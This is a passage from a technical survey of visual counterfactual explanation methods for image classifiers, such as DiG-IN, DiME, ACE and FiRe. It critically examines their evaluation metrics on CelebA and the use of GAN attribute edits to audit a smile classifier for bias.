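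Browne and Swift hoped that researchers would find meaning in a network's hidden units, so an explanation could mention, for example, a unit that responds to hubcaps. But they also cite a unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars, so this will not always work.

### Putting the class name in the prompt

A later paper, *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023), comes close to explanations of that kind. It uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures. It adjusts the model's inputs, which are the starting noise and the numerical encoding of the prompt, rather than pushing the image at each denoising step. The sampler adds no further randomness, so the same inputs always give the same image. The method can therefore measure the classifier's score on the finished image, follow the gradient back to the inputs, and repeat this 20 times. It does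 not use a robust classifier. To get cleaner gradients, it averages over 16 random crops of the image with a little noise added.

To find flips, the method maximises the log of the target score minus a penalty for changes to the background. Thirty volunteers compared its images with DVCE's for 30 photographs. They preferred the method's images in 59.5% of the comparisons and DVCE's in 18.1%, and rated the rest equal.

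But DiG-IN also has a second source of features, because it puts the name of the target class in the prompt. It captions the photograph, for example as "an image of a dog at the beach", and replaces "dog" with "cat". Stable Diffusion therefore generates cat features of its own before the classifier has any influence. For one polar bear, changing the prompt to "brown bear" already brought the target score to 0.76, and the search then raised it to 0.92. For a Walker hound with another hound breed, "redbone", as the target, the new prompt alone gave a score of 0.00, and the search raised it to 0.99. The classifier evidently had much more influence on the second picture than on the first. Reporting both scores for every image would be an easy way to let readers judge this influence.

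The search can also fail because it depends on the prompt. For the target "Clumber", a breed of spaniel, Stable Diffusion generated a person, and the search restored the background but never produced the dog.

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein also use DiG-IN to change the activity of a single neuron in a classifier's last layer. Earlier researchers had labelled some of these neurons as spurious, meaning that they respond to the background rather than the object. DiG-IN starts from a real photograph, raises or lowers the activity of one such neuron, and this time penalises changes to the object. Lowering the activity of one neuron associated with "fiddler crab" removed the sand around the crabs. The crab score fell in all six photographs shown, in one case from 0.93 to 0.04, although the crab had barely changed.

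This is stronger evidence than a flip, because the search targeted the neuron, not the crab score. Some of the fall is expected because last-layer neurons feed directly into the class scores, but the pictures show that this neuron is related to sand. However, raising a neuron associated with "bee" lowered the bee score in five of six photographs, perhaps because the edits also changed something else in the images.

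In a related experiment, the researchers edited photographs that did not show the target class. In a photograph of a grey whale, they increased the activation of a combination of neurons that earlier work had linked to "fireboat", apparently through jets of water. The fireboat score rose from 0.00 to 0.97. A similar edit for "great white shark" changed the surface of the water around an alligator and raised the shark score from 0.09 to 0.41, although the image still clearly showed an alligator and no shark.

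DiG-IN also searched for images that CLIP scored high for a given class and ConvNeXt scored low. CLIP matches images with text, and can classify a picture by comparing it with the class names. For "steel arch bridge" the search produced stone bridges, and for "wooden spoon" it produced spoons on wooden tables. The researchers then found that CLIP made the same mistakes on real photographs of arch bridges and of spoons on wooden tables. It labelled 14% of the viaducts in ImageNet's validation set as steel arch bridges.

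That set has only 50 photographs per class, so 14% is seven viaducts, and the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 26%. Finding a possible error in generated images and then measuring how common it is in photographs the search did not use is still a good use of a search.

### Fixing the region in advance

When a search can change the whole image, the viewer has to guess which of the changes mattered. Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations through Region Constraint*, give the example of a jay that an earlier method turned into a bulbul. The edit altered the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption. Their remedy is to choose a region first and let the search change only that. If $R$ is a mask with the value 1 inside the region and 0 outside, the edited image $x'$ must get the target prediction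 and also satisfy

$$(1-R)\odot x' = (1-R)\odot x,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two images pixel by pixel. In other words, everything outside the region stays exactly as it was.

The generator, a relative of diffusion models, fills in missing parts of images. Because the area around the missing part is intact, the classifier receives something closer to a normal photograph and gives better gradients. Smoothing those gradients from step to step helps further. The method needs neither a robust classifier nor a prompt with the class name, so of these methods it leaves the least doubt about which model's features the image shows. Sobieski and colleagues also chose a generator trained only on ImageNet, arguing that Stable Diffusion, which was trained on billions of images, could flip a prediction by adding things absent from the classifier's training data.

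They say that the constraint lets people draw causal conclusions about the classifier's reasoning, and in a limited sense it does. If only the jay's head has changed, then something about the head, not the branch or the caption, caused the flip. But a new head can differ in colour, texture and beak shape at once, and the constraint does not show which of these differences mattered.

A bigger problem is that changing almost any region can flip the prediction. By default, the method selects the parts of the image that score highest under an attribution technique, which estimates how much each pixel influenced the tested classifier's original prediction. To imitate regions that users might draw by hand, the researchers also tried randomly assigned, irregularly shaped masks. The table gives the share of images that flipped, with the same search settings within each pair of columns.

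| Classes | Selected region, 20% of image | Random mask, 10–20% | Selected region, 30% of image | Random mask, 20–30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra and sorrel | 97.4% | 87.6% | 99.7% | 92.2% |
| Cheetah and cougar | 99.9% | 96.6% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Egyptian and Persian cat | 100% | 96.9% | 100% | 99.3% |

The selected regions do somewhat better, especially for zebras. But when a random mask works at least 87% of the time, a flip inside a particular region is weak evidence that the classifier relies on that region more than on others. Sobieski and colleagues found the same thing with regions chosen by hand, where changing either a cat's paws or its snout made the classifier label it a tiger. The success with random masks does show the method's versatility, as they say, but it also weakens the causal interpretation of the flips. Many of the random masks must have covered part of the animal,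 so masks entirely in the background would be a more informative control.

The constraint can also hide a shortcut, because an edit confined to the fish cannot add a diver's cage or an angler's hands. Someone who wants to know what a classifier has wrongly learned should probably start by editing the whole image, or the background alone, and restrict edits to a narrower region only when they have a specific suspicion to test.

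Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, combine a fixed region with Stable Diffusion. They leave out the robust classifier because it can mislead people about where the features came from. Their method makes a heat map of the pixels that matter most for the original prediction, turns it into a mask, and sets the classifier's gradient to zero outside it. They prove that following this pruned gradient still raises the target score. The main step is that if $u$ is the full gradient and $v$ the pruned one, then $u \cdot v = \lVert v \rVert^2$, which is positive unless the mask removes everything. Like the similar guarantee for DVCE's cone, this does not show which visible feature raised the score.

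The method flipped at least 98% of predictions on the same three pairs of classes. But Stable Diffusion again receives the name of the target class as text, so even without the robust classifier, the tested classifier is not the only source of features. As a check, Luu and colleagues made new heat maps for some of the edited images, and these highlighted the changed features. That is encouraging but not very strong evidence, because the method had used the same kind of heat map to choose the region.

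Luu and colleagues interpret one of their pictures as showing that an Egyptian cat with longer and fluffier fur would count as a Persian. This may well be true of the classifier, and someone could test it by using an editor with no access to the classifier to lengthen the fur in a few hundred pictures of Egyptian cats, leaving the faces unchanged, and counting how many predictions change.

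## Flips on celebrity faces and how they are scored

People have mostly judged the ImageNet images from these searches by eye. For faces, researchers also have a standard test with numerical scores. It uses CelebA's roughly 200,000 portraits and DenseNet-121, a common type of neural network, which classifies each face as smiling or not, or as young or not. The search must edit a face so that the label flips. Successive papers since 2022 have reported nearly the same metrics on this task, and the scores have improved a great deal. But the metrics mostly measure the quality of the edited picture, and a method can edit faces very well without revealing much about the classifier.

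### From noise or from an attack

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiME. It works much like DVCE but gets the clean image for the classifier the slow way, by letting the diffusion model completely denoise a copy of the current noisy image $x_t$ at every step. It gives the result $\hat x_0$ to the classifier and computes the gradient of a loss $L$, which is large if the label is still the old one or the face no longer resembles the original. To carry the gradient back to the noisy image, DiME treats the noise as fixed, which gives

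$$\nabla_{x_t} L = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\,\nabla_{\hat x_0} L.$$

DiME then takes one guided denoising step and repeats the process, starting from step 60 of 200. One picture therefore needs 60 + 59 + … + 1 runs of the diffusion model, or about 1,800. If the prediction hasn't flipped, it tries again with stronger classifier guidance.

In a small sample, adding and removing noise without guidance flipped 8.6% of the predictions, while the full DiME method flipped 97.9%. A version that stopped guiding once the prediction flipped reached 97.3%. Its flipped images had an average score of 0.65 for the new label, compared with 0.92 for the full method, so DiME usually moves images well past the decision boundary.

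ACE, which Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, proposed a year later, starts from an adversarial attack. To keep the attack from producing invisible pixel noise, ACE puts a filter $F$ in front of the classifier, which adds a little noise to the picture and uses a diffusion model to remove it again. The attack then takes 50 gradient steps to minimise

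$$\text{loss}\bigl(f(F(x')), \text{target}\bigr) + \lambda\, d(x, x').$$

Only changes that survive the filter can lower the loss, and these tend to be visible, such as a wider mouth.

In a second stage, ACE marks the regions that changed most, uses the diffusion model to redraw them, and restores the original pixels everywhere else. The paper includes this stage because denoising may alter a person's hairstyle during an edit to the smile, and hairstyle is "presumably uncorrelated" with smiling. This makes a cleaner picture, but it assumes that the discarded changes don't matter to the classifier. If hair contributed a little to the smile score, ACE could remove the evidence by restoring the original hair and still flip the classification by changing the mouth.

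### What the scores measure

The flip ratio is the share of images on which the search succeeds. It can be high even if the classifier does not depend heavily on any attribute, as in the example with 200 weak edits.

The flip ratio also affects the other scores, because researchers usually compute those on successful flips only. Published results for DiVE, an earlier method that searches a latent space, were good for smiles, but when Jeanneret and colleagues reran it for their DiME paper, it flipped only 44.6% of the predictions. With more optimisation steps it flipped 92.0%, but the share of edited faces that still looked like the same person fell from 97.3% to 73.4%. Some of the fall probably came from the longer search changing faces more, and some from the calculation now including harder faces that had not flipped before.

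Realism usually means the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. A standard network turns every image into a list of features, and FID compares the features' means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ in two sets of images:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\bigl(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\bigr).$$

A lower FID is better, but when it compares the original photographs with their edited versions, a method that changes nothing gets a perfect 0. The ACE paper tries to correct for this with sFID, which splits the photographs in two and compares the edited versions of one part with the originals of the other. For smiles, ACE's FID is 60% lower than DiME's (1.27 against 3.17), but its sFID is only 19% lower (3.97 against 4.89).

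Even a good realism score can hide broken pictures. Oueslati and colleagues compared their own CelebA method with an existing diffusion method that flipped slightly more predictions (99.8% against 97.9%) and preserved identity slightly better. A face detector nevertheless failed more often on the existing method's images. (They also use the name sFID for a different score, which applies FID to small windows of the image.)

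To check identity, researchers run the original and edited faces through a face-recognition network and compare the resulting feature vectors. Face verification accuracy is the share of pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.5. Almost every recent method scores close to 100%, so the ACE paper suggests reporting the average similarity instead. Neither measure uses the classifier under test. A high score is desirable if the classifier responds only to mouths. If it also responds to features that make a person recognisable, an edit that shows this may score worse.

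Researchers compute the mean number of attributes changed (MNAC) with another network, which detects CelebA's 40 attributes. They count how many attributes it labels differently in the original and edited faces, and treat a low number as good. The DiME paper explains why a higher number can be better. If a smile classifier has also learned to use several attributes that often accompany smiles, a method that reveals them all will have a higher MNAC than one that can edit only mouths.

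### Correlation difference and COUT

Jeanneret and colleagues proposed correlation difference, or CD, as a remedy. For each face $x$ and attribute $a$, they record the change in the detector's answer,

$$\delta_a(x) = O_a(x') - O_a(x),$$

which is 1 if the attribute appears, −1 if it disappears and 0 otherwise. Across all successful edits, they correlate the changes in $a$ with the changes in the target attribute $q$, such as smiling. They compare this correlation, $c'_{qa}$, with the correlation $c_{qa}$ between the two attributes in CelebA's own labels, and add up the differences:

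$$\text{CD} = \sum_a \bigl| c_{qa} - c'_{qa} \bigr|.$$

Lower is better. DiME scored 2.30 and DiVE 2.36, a much smaller gap than their MNAC scores of 3.72 and 4.63 had suggested.

A method gets a better CD if it changes the attributes that correlate with smiling in the data. This is a fair test only if the classifier relies on those attributes about as strongly as they correlate with smiling. Suppose smiling and lipstick have a correlation of 0.3 in the labels, but the classifier ignores lipstick. A faithful search leaves lipstick alone, which adds 0.3 to its CD. A method whose generator entangles the two attributes, and so tends to put lipstick on smiling faces, could add nothing and score better with a less correct explanation.

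CD also needs a detector that can judge each attribute separately. The DiME paper criticises earlier work for assuming this, because the detector learns from the same photographs, in which many attributes occur together. If the detector has learned to associate high cheekbones with smiles, it may report higher cheekbones when only the mouth has changed. CD still uses that detector despite this problem. A better check would be to edit one attribute at a time and measure how often the detector reports changes in the others.

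COUT, a score from Khorram and Fuxin, does use the classifier under test. It copies pixels from the edited photograph into the original, starting with those that changed most, and records the classifier's scores for the old and new labels along the way. COUT is the area under the new label's curve minus the area under the old label's, on a scale from −1 to 1. A high COUT means that the largest changes in the picture move the prediction quickly, which is evidence about the classifier. But an adversarial example that changes a single pixel would score close to 1, because the prediction would flip as soon as that pixel was copied. COUT also rewards edits that push the classifier's score far past the decision boundary. COUT values from different papers may not be comparable, because *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses the same name for the rise in the target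 score divided by the change in the classifier's internal features.

### Five sets of edits for the same classifiers

*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares methods using the same classifiers, photographs and scores. The table gives its figures for DiME, two versions of ACE with different distance measures, and two newer diffusion methods, *MaskDiME* (2026) and FiRe itself. Higher numbers are better for flips, identity and COUT but worse for the other scores.

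| Label | Method | Flips (%) | FID | sFID | Same identity (%) | MNAC | CD | COUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | DiME | 97.2 | 3.17 | 4.89 | 98.3 | 3.72 | 2.30 | 0.53 |
| Smiling | ACE, absolute distance | 97.6 | 1.27 | 3.97 | 99.9 | 2.94 | 1.73 | 0.78 |
| Smiling | ACE, Euclidean distance | 84.3 | 1.90 | 4.56 | 99.9 | 2.77 | 1.56 | 0.62 |
| Smiling | MaskDiME | 100.0 | 0.71 | 3.29 | 100.0 | 2.78 | 2.41 | 0.87 |
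| Smiling | FiRe | 100.0 | 0.69 | 3.14 | 100.0 | 1.71 | 2.59 | 0.57 |
| Young | DiME | 99.0 | 4.15 | 5.89 | 95.3 | 3.13 | 3.27 | 0.44 |
| Young | ACE, absolute distance | 96.2 | 1.45 | 4.12 | 99.6 | 3.20 | 2.94 | 0.72 |
| Young | ACE, Euclidean distance | 77.5 | 2.08 | 4.62 | 99.6 | 2.94 | 2.82 | 0.56 |
| Young | MaskDiME | 100.0 | 0.77 | 3.33 | 100.0 | 2.22 | 3.21 | 0.79 |
| Young | FiRe | 100.0 | 0.73 | 3.29 | 100.0 | 1.81 | 3.43 | 0.54 |

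FiRe has the most realistic images and changes the fewest attributes, but it has the worst CD of the five on both labels. The best CD belongs to the version of ACE that flips the fewest predictions, so it may owe some of its lead to easier faces. (The ACE paper gives success rates of at least 95% for all its versions, so the two groups may have counted differently.)

All five methods explain the same smile classifier, so the fall in MNAC from 3.72 to 1.71 shows that the methods have become better at leaving other attributes unchanged, not that the classifier depends less on them.

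FiRe's design shows how this happens. It adds a fixed amount of noise to the photograph, then repeatedly adjusts the noisy version with the classifier's gradient, using a network that predicts the clean image in one step. For smiles, it takes the 5% of pixels that most affect the target score, keeps only the largest connected patch of them, and widens that patch slightly, so the final image differs from the original only in and around one such patch. FiRe stops once the target score reaches 0.85. If a classifier responded to both mouths and hair, FiRe would probably change only the mouth.

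Zeng and colleagues also tested the parts of their method separately, on a higher-resolution version of CelebA. Without any mask, the method changed 2.95 attributes on average and had a COUT of 0.88. With FiRe's masks, it changed 1.44 attributes and COUT fell to 0.68. Adjusting the strength of the push and stopping early lowered these to 1.22 and 0.62. It is reasonable to prefer the finished version's pictures, but the masks and adjustments are choices about how to present an explanation and don't show what the classifier uses.

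FiRe's speed may matter more for auditing. It makes 1,000 edited images in 6.4 minutes, about three times as fast as MaskDiME, which makes it easier to look for patterns across many photographs. Methods also continue to compete on realism, and *CLEAR* (2026) reports the best FID and sFID in its own comparison on the higher-resolution faces.

### Leaving the classifier out

*CounterFlow* is missing from the table because it was tested only on small images of digits and objects. It also works quite differently from the methods in the table. During training, it pairs images from one class with similar-looking images from another and learns a path from each image to its partner. The classifier sorts the images into classes and contributes a term to the training loss. To edit a new image, CounterFlow follows the learned path without using the classifier's gradient.

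It flipped 99.6% of predictions on digits and 100% on objects. FastDiME, a faster variant of DiME, flipped 16% on objects. In most of the example paths, the prediction flips early and the remaining steps make the image look more like the new class. Most of the visible change is therefore unnecessary for the flip and comes from what the model has learned about how, say, trucks differ from cars.

*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) removes the classifier from the procedure altogether. It starts with two sets of medical images, such as brain scans with and without tumours, and a GAN that can reproduce them. Other networks learn to split each image's latent code into a part that both sets share and a part specific to one set. During training, a discriminator is trained to predict from the shared part which set a scan came from, while the networks learn to make this impossible.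 Exchanging the specific part between scans then adds or removes a tumour.

He and Gori show the scans to a classifier only after editing them. Adding tumours flipped 95.3% of its predictions, compared with 97.7% for ACE and 94.7% for DiME. Removing them flipped 91.4%, compared with 89.5% for ACE and 74.1% for DiME. Their images also had the best FID in both directions, and each took a quarter of a second to make, compared with 21 seconds for ACE and almost five minutes for DiME.

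This explanation method does extremely well on the usual scores, but it would produce exactly the same images for any classifier. Suppose the tumour scans came from a different scanner, which left a faint mark on them. One classifier might detect the tumours and another only the mark. The exchange would probably transfer both the tumour and the mark, flip both classifiers' predictions and earn similar scores each time. He and Gori count independence from the classifier's biases as an advantage. It helps when showing how two groups of scans differ, but someone checking a classifier for shortcuts wants to see its biases.

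The method is more useful as a kind of audit. The edit was chosen without using the classifier, so 95.3% is a fair estimate of how often this edit changes the classifier's predictions. But the edit combines everything that distinguishes the two sets of scans, so the flip rate does not show which difference the classifier responds to.

### More classifiers and more targets

In *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023) wanted to replace hand-picked examples with a systematic test. They made 92,400 edits of ImageNet photographs, covering six trained classifiers, one network with random weights, and four versions of the search. They then checked whether other classifiers assigned the edited images to the target class.

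With DVCE's full method and sensible target classes, edits made for the accurate classifier ConvNeXt flipped its prediction 95% of the time, but four other classifiers assigned the target class to only 28% to 54% of the same images. When Väth and colleagues removed the robust classifier that DVCE also uses, ConvNeXt's prediction still flipped 83% of the time, but the others' agreement fell to between 1% and 20%. Most of that agreement therefore seems to have depended on the robust classifier.

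The untrained network's own prediction never changed to the target class, yet five trained classifiers assigned that class to 14% to 23% of the images made for it. Without the robust classifier, this fell to 4% or less. An untrained network has not learned any features of leopards or volcanoes, so those features must have come from the robust classifier. Väth and colleagues recommend discarding images that fail to flip the tested classifier. This would remove the images made for the untrained network, but it would not detect the mixture of features in successful flips.

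Agreement between classifiers is a useful test for adversarial examples, but it doesn't measure whether an explanation is correct. If ConvNeXt had a shortcut that no other classifier shared, a counterfactual that showed the shortcut perfectly would flip only ConvNeXt's prediction. Väth and colleagues similarly warn against reading low agreement as a failure of the search.

The smiling and young tests are also limited because each prediction can flip in only one direction. In *Does Target Class Matter?*, Kareem, Bosman and colleagues reran five older methods on nine networks, using handwritten digits and small photographs of objects. For each of 100 images, they tried every possible target class. On digits, the methods reached between 27% and 69% of the targets, but they reached at least one target for between 77% and 100% of the images. The method with the lowest overall rate turned a 4 into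 a 9 in 57% of attempts, but a 7 into a 6 in only 9%. A paper that reports one convenient target per image could make such a method look far better than it is.

They also compared several measures of plausibility. One measures how well networks trained to reconstruct images of a single class can reconstruct the edited image. Another measures the edited image's similarity to training images of the target class. A third, Moran's $I$, comes from geography and measures whether neighbouring pixels have similar values, so scattered noise scores badly. The reconstruction and similarity measures were almost unrelated, with rank correlations of 0.01 on digits and −0.07 on objects. Moran's $I$ correlated slightly better with the similarity measure, at 0.26 and 0.17. On both datasets, one method ranked first on reconstruction and last on the other two measures.

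The study includes no diffusion methods, and some methods explained slightly different versions of the same network because their programs needed different software. Some failures also came from bugs or time limits. Any comparison of published methods has to deal with such problems, but the disagreement is too large to justify ranking methods by a single plausibility score.

### Judging an explanation by its use

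Bender and colleagues argue that a poor picture that correctly reveals a classifier's flaw is more useful than a beautiful one that doesn't. They propose three requirements, adapted from 1990s work on explaining expert systems. Fidelity means that the edit follows the classifier's main behaviour. Understandability means that the edit changes only a few things, each of which people can name. Sufficiency means that several different edits together give enough information to act on.

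To test fidelity, they train a copy of the classifier to imitate its outputs, starting from different random weights, and count how many flips also work on the copy. A flip that exploits a quirk of the original's weights should fail. They also check how often the edit changes the feature that the classifier mainly depends on, where they know what that is. For understandability, they record the change in each attribute as a list $\Delta$ and compute

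$$1 - \frac{\text{average of the other } |\Delta|}{\text{largest } |\Delta|},$$

which is 1 if only one attribute changes. For sufficiency, they make two edits of the same image and take 1 minus the cosine similarity of their two lists. This is stricter than DiME's test of diversity, which measures how different repeated runs look and so can reward random variation.

Their own method, SCE, searches for edits using a smoothed imitation of the classifier and prevents each new edit from repeating earlier ones. On a classifier for blond hair, DiME flipped 92% of predictions and SCE 91%, but only 64.1% of DiME's flips also worked on the copy used in the test, compared with 97.8% of SCE's. The test may favour SCE somewhat, since both SCE's search and the test use imitations of the original classifier.

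The most useful of their measures is the gain from repairing the classifier. A program that stands in for a well-informed user examines the edited images and proposes new training data, and the classifier then trains again. The gain is the share of its errors that disappear:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before}}{1 - \text{accuracy before}}.$$

In one test, Bender and colleagues planted a shortcut by adding a small copyright tag that correlated with smiling. DiME flipped 88.5% of the predictions, but its images removed only 3.0% of the errors. ACE flipped 34.0% and removed 37.8% of the errors, while SCE flipped 94.0% and removed 69.6%. The method with the higher flip ratio therefore did not always remove more errors.

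This measure requires a known flaw and a simulated user who recognises it, so Bender and colleagues report no gain for the ordinary smile classifier. SCE reduced that classifier's smile score either by covering the smile with heavy make-up or by drawing a dark outline around the face and leaving the mouth unchanged.

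## Changing chosen attributes in a smile classifier's input

In one of the images from Bender and colleagues' search, heavy make-up covered the smile and lowered the classifier's score. Make-up usually had the opposite effect on a different CelebA smile classifier, which Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) audited in *Detecting Bias with Generative Counterfactual Face Attribute Augmentation*, an earlier version of their paper on hair length and smiling. When they added make-up to generated faces, 12.4% of the "not smiling" predictions changed to "smiling", and only 1.6% of the "smiling" predictions changed to "not smiling".

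They contrast their approach with methods that search for the change that most affects the output. Because they chose the edit in advance, the 12.4% is a fair estimate of how often it changes a "not smiling" prediction. However, the edit may have added more than make-up.

### Finding the make-up direction

Denton and colleagues trained a GAN on CelebA to turn a code of 128 random numbers into a face. They trained it without the labels, so they had to find out which way to move a code to add make-up.

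CelebA's labels tell them which photographs show make-up, but a photograph does not come with a code. They therefore generated faces $G(z)$ from random codes $z$ and trained an encoder $E$ to recover the codes, by minimising

$$\lVert z - E(G(z)) \rVert^2.$$

The encoder then supplied codes for 800 photographs with heavy make-up and 800 without. A linear classifier, trained on 80% of these codes, separated the two groups with a flat boundary, $w \cdot z + b = 0$. The attribute direction is the line at right angles to that boundary, scaled to length 1:

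$$d = \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}.$$

The edited face is $G(z + i\,d)$. Raising $i$ from 0 to 1 adds make-up gradually, and lowering it to −1 removes it.

Smiling is correlated with several other attributes in CelebA. If faces with make-up smiled more often than faces without it, the boundary between the two groups would partly separate smiling from non-smiling faces, and moving a face along the "make-up" direction would also widen its mouth. To prevent this, the researchers gave both groups the same share of smiling faces. They also balanced the groups on CelebA's "Male" label.

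The random codes have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, so a full step always moves a code by one standard deviation. The visible changes can still differ in size. A full step might add obvious lipstick in one direction but only faint stubble in another, so a larger effect for lipstick would not prove that the classifier is more sensitive to lipstick than to beards.

The idea of an attribute direction comes from TCAV, a method that finds a similar direction inside the classifier itself. TCAV measures the share of images for which a tiny step in that direction raises a class score, but not how much the score rises. Bjøru and colleagues tested a classifier that labels faces as attractive or not. They added arched eyebrows to pictures of young women it had classified as unattractive, and only 3.4% of the predictions changed, although TCAV gave the same attribute a score of 99.5%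 for women. Editing the picture and running the classifier again is more work, but it measures the size of the effect.

*Controlled Face Manipulation and Synthesis for Data Augmentation* (2026) still uses linear directions, which it finds in the latent space of a diffusion-based generator, and adds a step to suppress unwanted changes.

### Scores, flips and real photographs

Denton and colleagues measure the effect on the score as

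$$S_f(d) = \mathbb{E}_z\bigl[f(G(z+d)) - f(G(z))\bigr],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_z$ means the average over random codes. With $y = 1$ for a "smiling" prediction and $y = 0$ otherwise, the effect on the classification is the flip rate

$$S_y(d) = P_z\bigl[y(G(z+d)) \neq y(G(z))\bigr].$$

They also report the flips in each direction:

$$S_y^{1\to0}(d) = P_z\bigl[y(G(z+d)) = 0 \mid y(G(z)) = 1\bigr],$$

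$$S_y^{0\to1}(d) = P_z\bigl[y(G(z+d)) = 1 \mid y(G(z)) = 0\bigr].$$

These last two rates have different denominators. Adding a goatee flipped 12.4% of the faces first classified as "smiling" and 0.9% of those first classified as "not smiling". If the two groups were the same size, the share of "smiling" predictions would fall by 5.75 percentage points. The later version of the paper uses this kind of net change for $S_y$, so the separate rates matter more.

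The classifier labelled 89.3% of the real test photographs correctly. Denton and colleagues used generated faces to test its sensitivity to CelebA's attributes, and picked out six attributes that seemed relevant to fairness. The table lists the results for those six alongside the classifier's errors on real photographs with and without each attribute. A missed smile is a smiling face classified as not smiling, and a false smile is the reverse.

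| Attribute added | Smiling → not smiling | Not smiling → smiling | Missed smiles, with / without | False smiles, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 7.0% | 2.6% | 6.5% / 8.2% | 13.4% / 17.7% |
| Five o'clock shadow | 11.8% | 2.2% | 8.1% / 6.8% | 12.0% / 14.7% |
| Goatee | 12.4% | 0.9% | 13.0% / 6.7% | 10.5% / 14.7% |
| No beard | 0.8% | 11.8% | 6.4% / 11.7% | 15.3% / 10.7% |
| Heavy make-up | 1.6% | 12.4% | 4.1% / 9.8% | 19.0% / 12.3% |
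| Lipstick | 1.7% | 16.3% | 4.2% / 11.3% | 17.5% / 12.1% |

The results from the edits and the real photographs mostly agree. The classifier misses more smiles on real faces with goatees and wrongly detects more smiles on real faces with make-up, as the edits would suggest. The only exception is missed smiles among young people, where the photographs show the opposite effect. But the photographs with and without each attribute show different people. The classifier missed 11.2% of the smiles in photographs labelled male and 5.0% of the others, so the goatee itself may not be responsible. The edits are supposed to isolate its effect by changing the goatee on the same face.

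The average score changed almost in proportion to the size of the step, so half a step of make-up had about half the effect. The conclusion therefore does not depend much on the step length. This proportionality may not hold for every attribute. Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, imagine an age classifier whose predicted age rises as a young person's brown hair turns grey, then falls when the hair is white enough to look like a fashionable dye.

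They therefore edit one image gradually with a text-guided diffusion model and average the absolute change in the classifier's output at each step, so that a rise and a later fall do not cancel. Random fluctuations also increase this average, so they compare it with the averages from 10,000 random reorderings of the steps. They tested the method on three classifiers of cats and dogs, two of them trained on data where fur colour predicted the species. The average change was 0.0109 and 0.0110 for those two and 0.0099 for the normally trained one. All three results were statistically significant, but only the two biased classifiers changed their predictions, so a significant response to fur colour is evidently not enough to identify a shortcut.

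### Half-smiles count for more

The size of an average effect depends on how clearly the faces were smiling to begin with, because the score cannot go below 0 or above 1. Classifiers like this one usually compute an unlimited number $t$ first and then squeeze it into that range with

$$f = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Suppose make-up adds 0.5 to $t$ for every face. A face with a score of 0.5 goes up to 0.62, but a face with 0.95 goes up only to 0.97. If a tenth of the faces start at 0.5 and the rest at 0.95, the average effect is about 0.03. If half of them start at 0.5, it is about 0.07, with exactly the same classifier. (In the worked mouth-and-hair classifier, the average effect did not depend on the faces because its score had no limits.)

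The measured effect therefore depends on which faces are edited. In their main test, Denton and colleagues edited faces that a GAN had generated from random codes, rather than photographs. The GAN was trained on celebrity portraits, many of which probably show a clear smile or none. They mention that smile detection could be used in an app that adds an effect when someone smiles. Such an app would process every stage between a straight face and a grin, and make-up might change its results more than the overall average suggests. An auditor could report the effect separately for faces with low, middling and high original scores. This isn't selection on the outcome, because the auditor sorts the faces before editing them.

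### What else the make-up direction changes

The main objection to these results is entanglement. Moving a code in the make-up direction sometimes also added or removed a beard or changed the length of the hair. Denton and colleagues attribute this to conventions about how men and women should look, which make these features occur together in CelebA. Balancing the photographs can only partly solve this, because the number of groups grows quickly with the number of attributes. Two yes-or-no attributes divide the photographs into four groups, but ten would divide them into 1,024, more than the 800 photographs on each side of the boundary.

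Five of the six rows in the table may therefore be partly the same result. If adding make-up tends to remove a beard, and removing a beard tends to add make-up, both edits move a face from a typical male celebrity's appearance towards a typical female one's. Denton and colleagues deliberately did not edit the "Male" attribute, because they thought that changing a set of Hollywood conventions and calling the result gender would reinforce the idea that men and women should look a certain way. Because the attributes are entangled, their other edits probably changed some of those conventions anyway.

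A large effect may mean that the classifier is responding to something irrelevant to smiling, or that the edit changed the smile. The researchers looked at the pictures to tell which. The direction for high cheekbones visibly changed the mouth, so they drew no conclusion about bias from it. For youth, blond hair, stubble and make-up, the mouths looked nearly identical before and after the edit, although the predictions changed.

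That was their own judgement of example images. They proposed asking human raters to help separate the classifier's bias from bias in the generator or the labels, but left this to future work. The raters would need careful instructions, because if make-up makes a face look happier to them too, they will report more of a smile even when the mouth hasn't moved. It might be better to show them only the mouth.

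Newer generators still make unintended changes, and some demographic groups are affected more than others. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) tests 40 edits and finds that, for almost all models, hair edits cause the largest demographic differences in unintended changes. In one comparison by skin tone, curly hair was among the ten most unequal edits for six models, and all six made more unintended changes to darker-skinned faces. An auditor who used one of these models to curl people's hair could find a larger effect for darker-skinned people even if the classifier responded to curly hair the same way for everyone.

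### Passing a change through a causal graph

Some of the accompanying changes may belong in the edit. People's hair tends to turn grey as they age, so an audit of age might reasonably change the hair too. Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, criticise Denton and colleagues for ignoring such causal relationships. In a chest scan, for example, age may affect the relative size of the organs, so changing age alone would be unrealistic.

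Their generator receives a list of attributes $a$ separately from the code $z$, which holds everything else about the image. An edit has three steps, which follow the causal theory of Judea Pearl. In abduction, an encoder infers the code from the photograph and its attributes. In action, the auditor sets one attribute to a new value. In prediction, a causal graph updates any attributes that depend on it, which gives a new list $a_c$. The edited image is then

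$$x_c = G(E(x,a),\, a_c).$$

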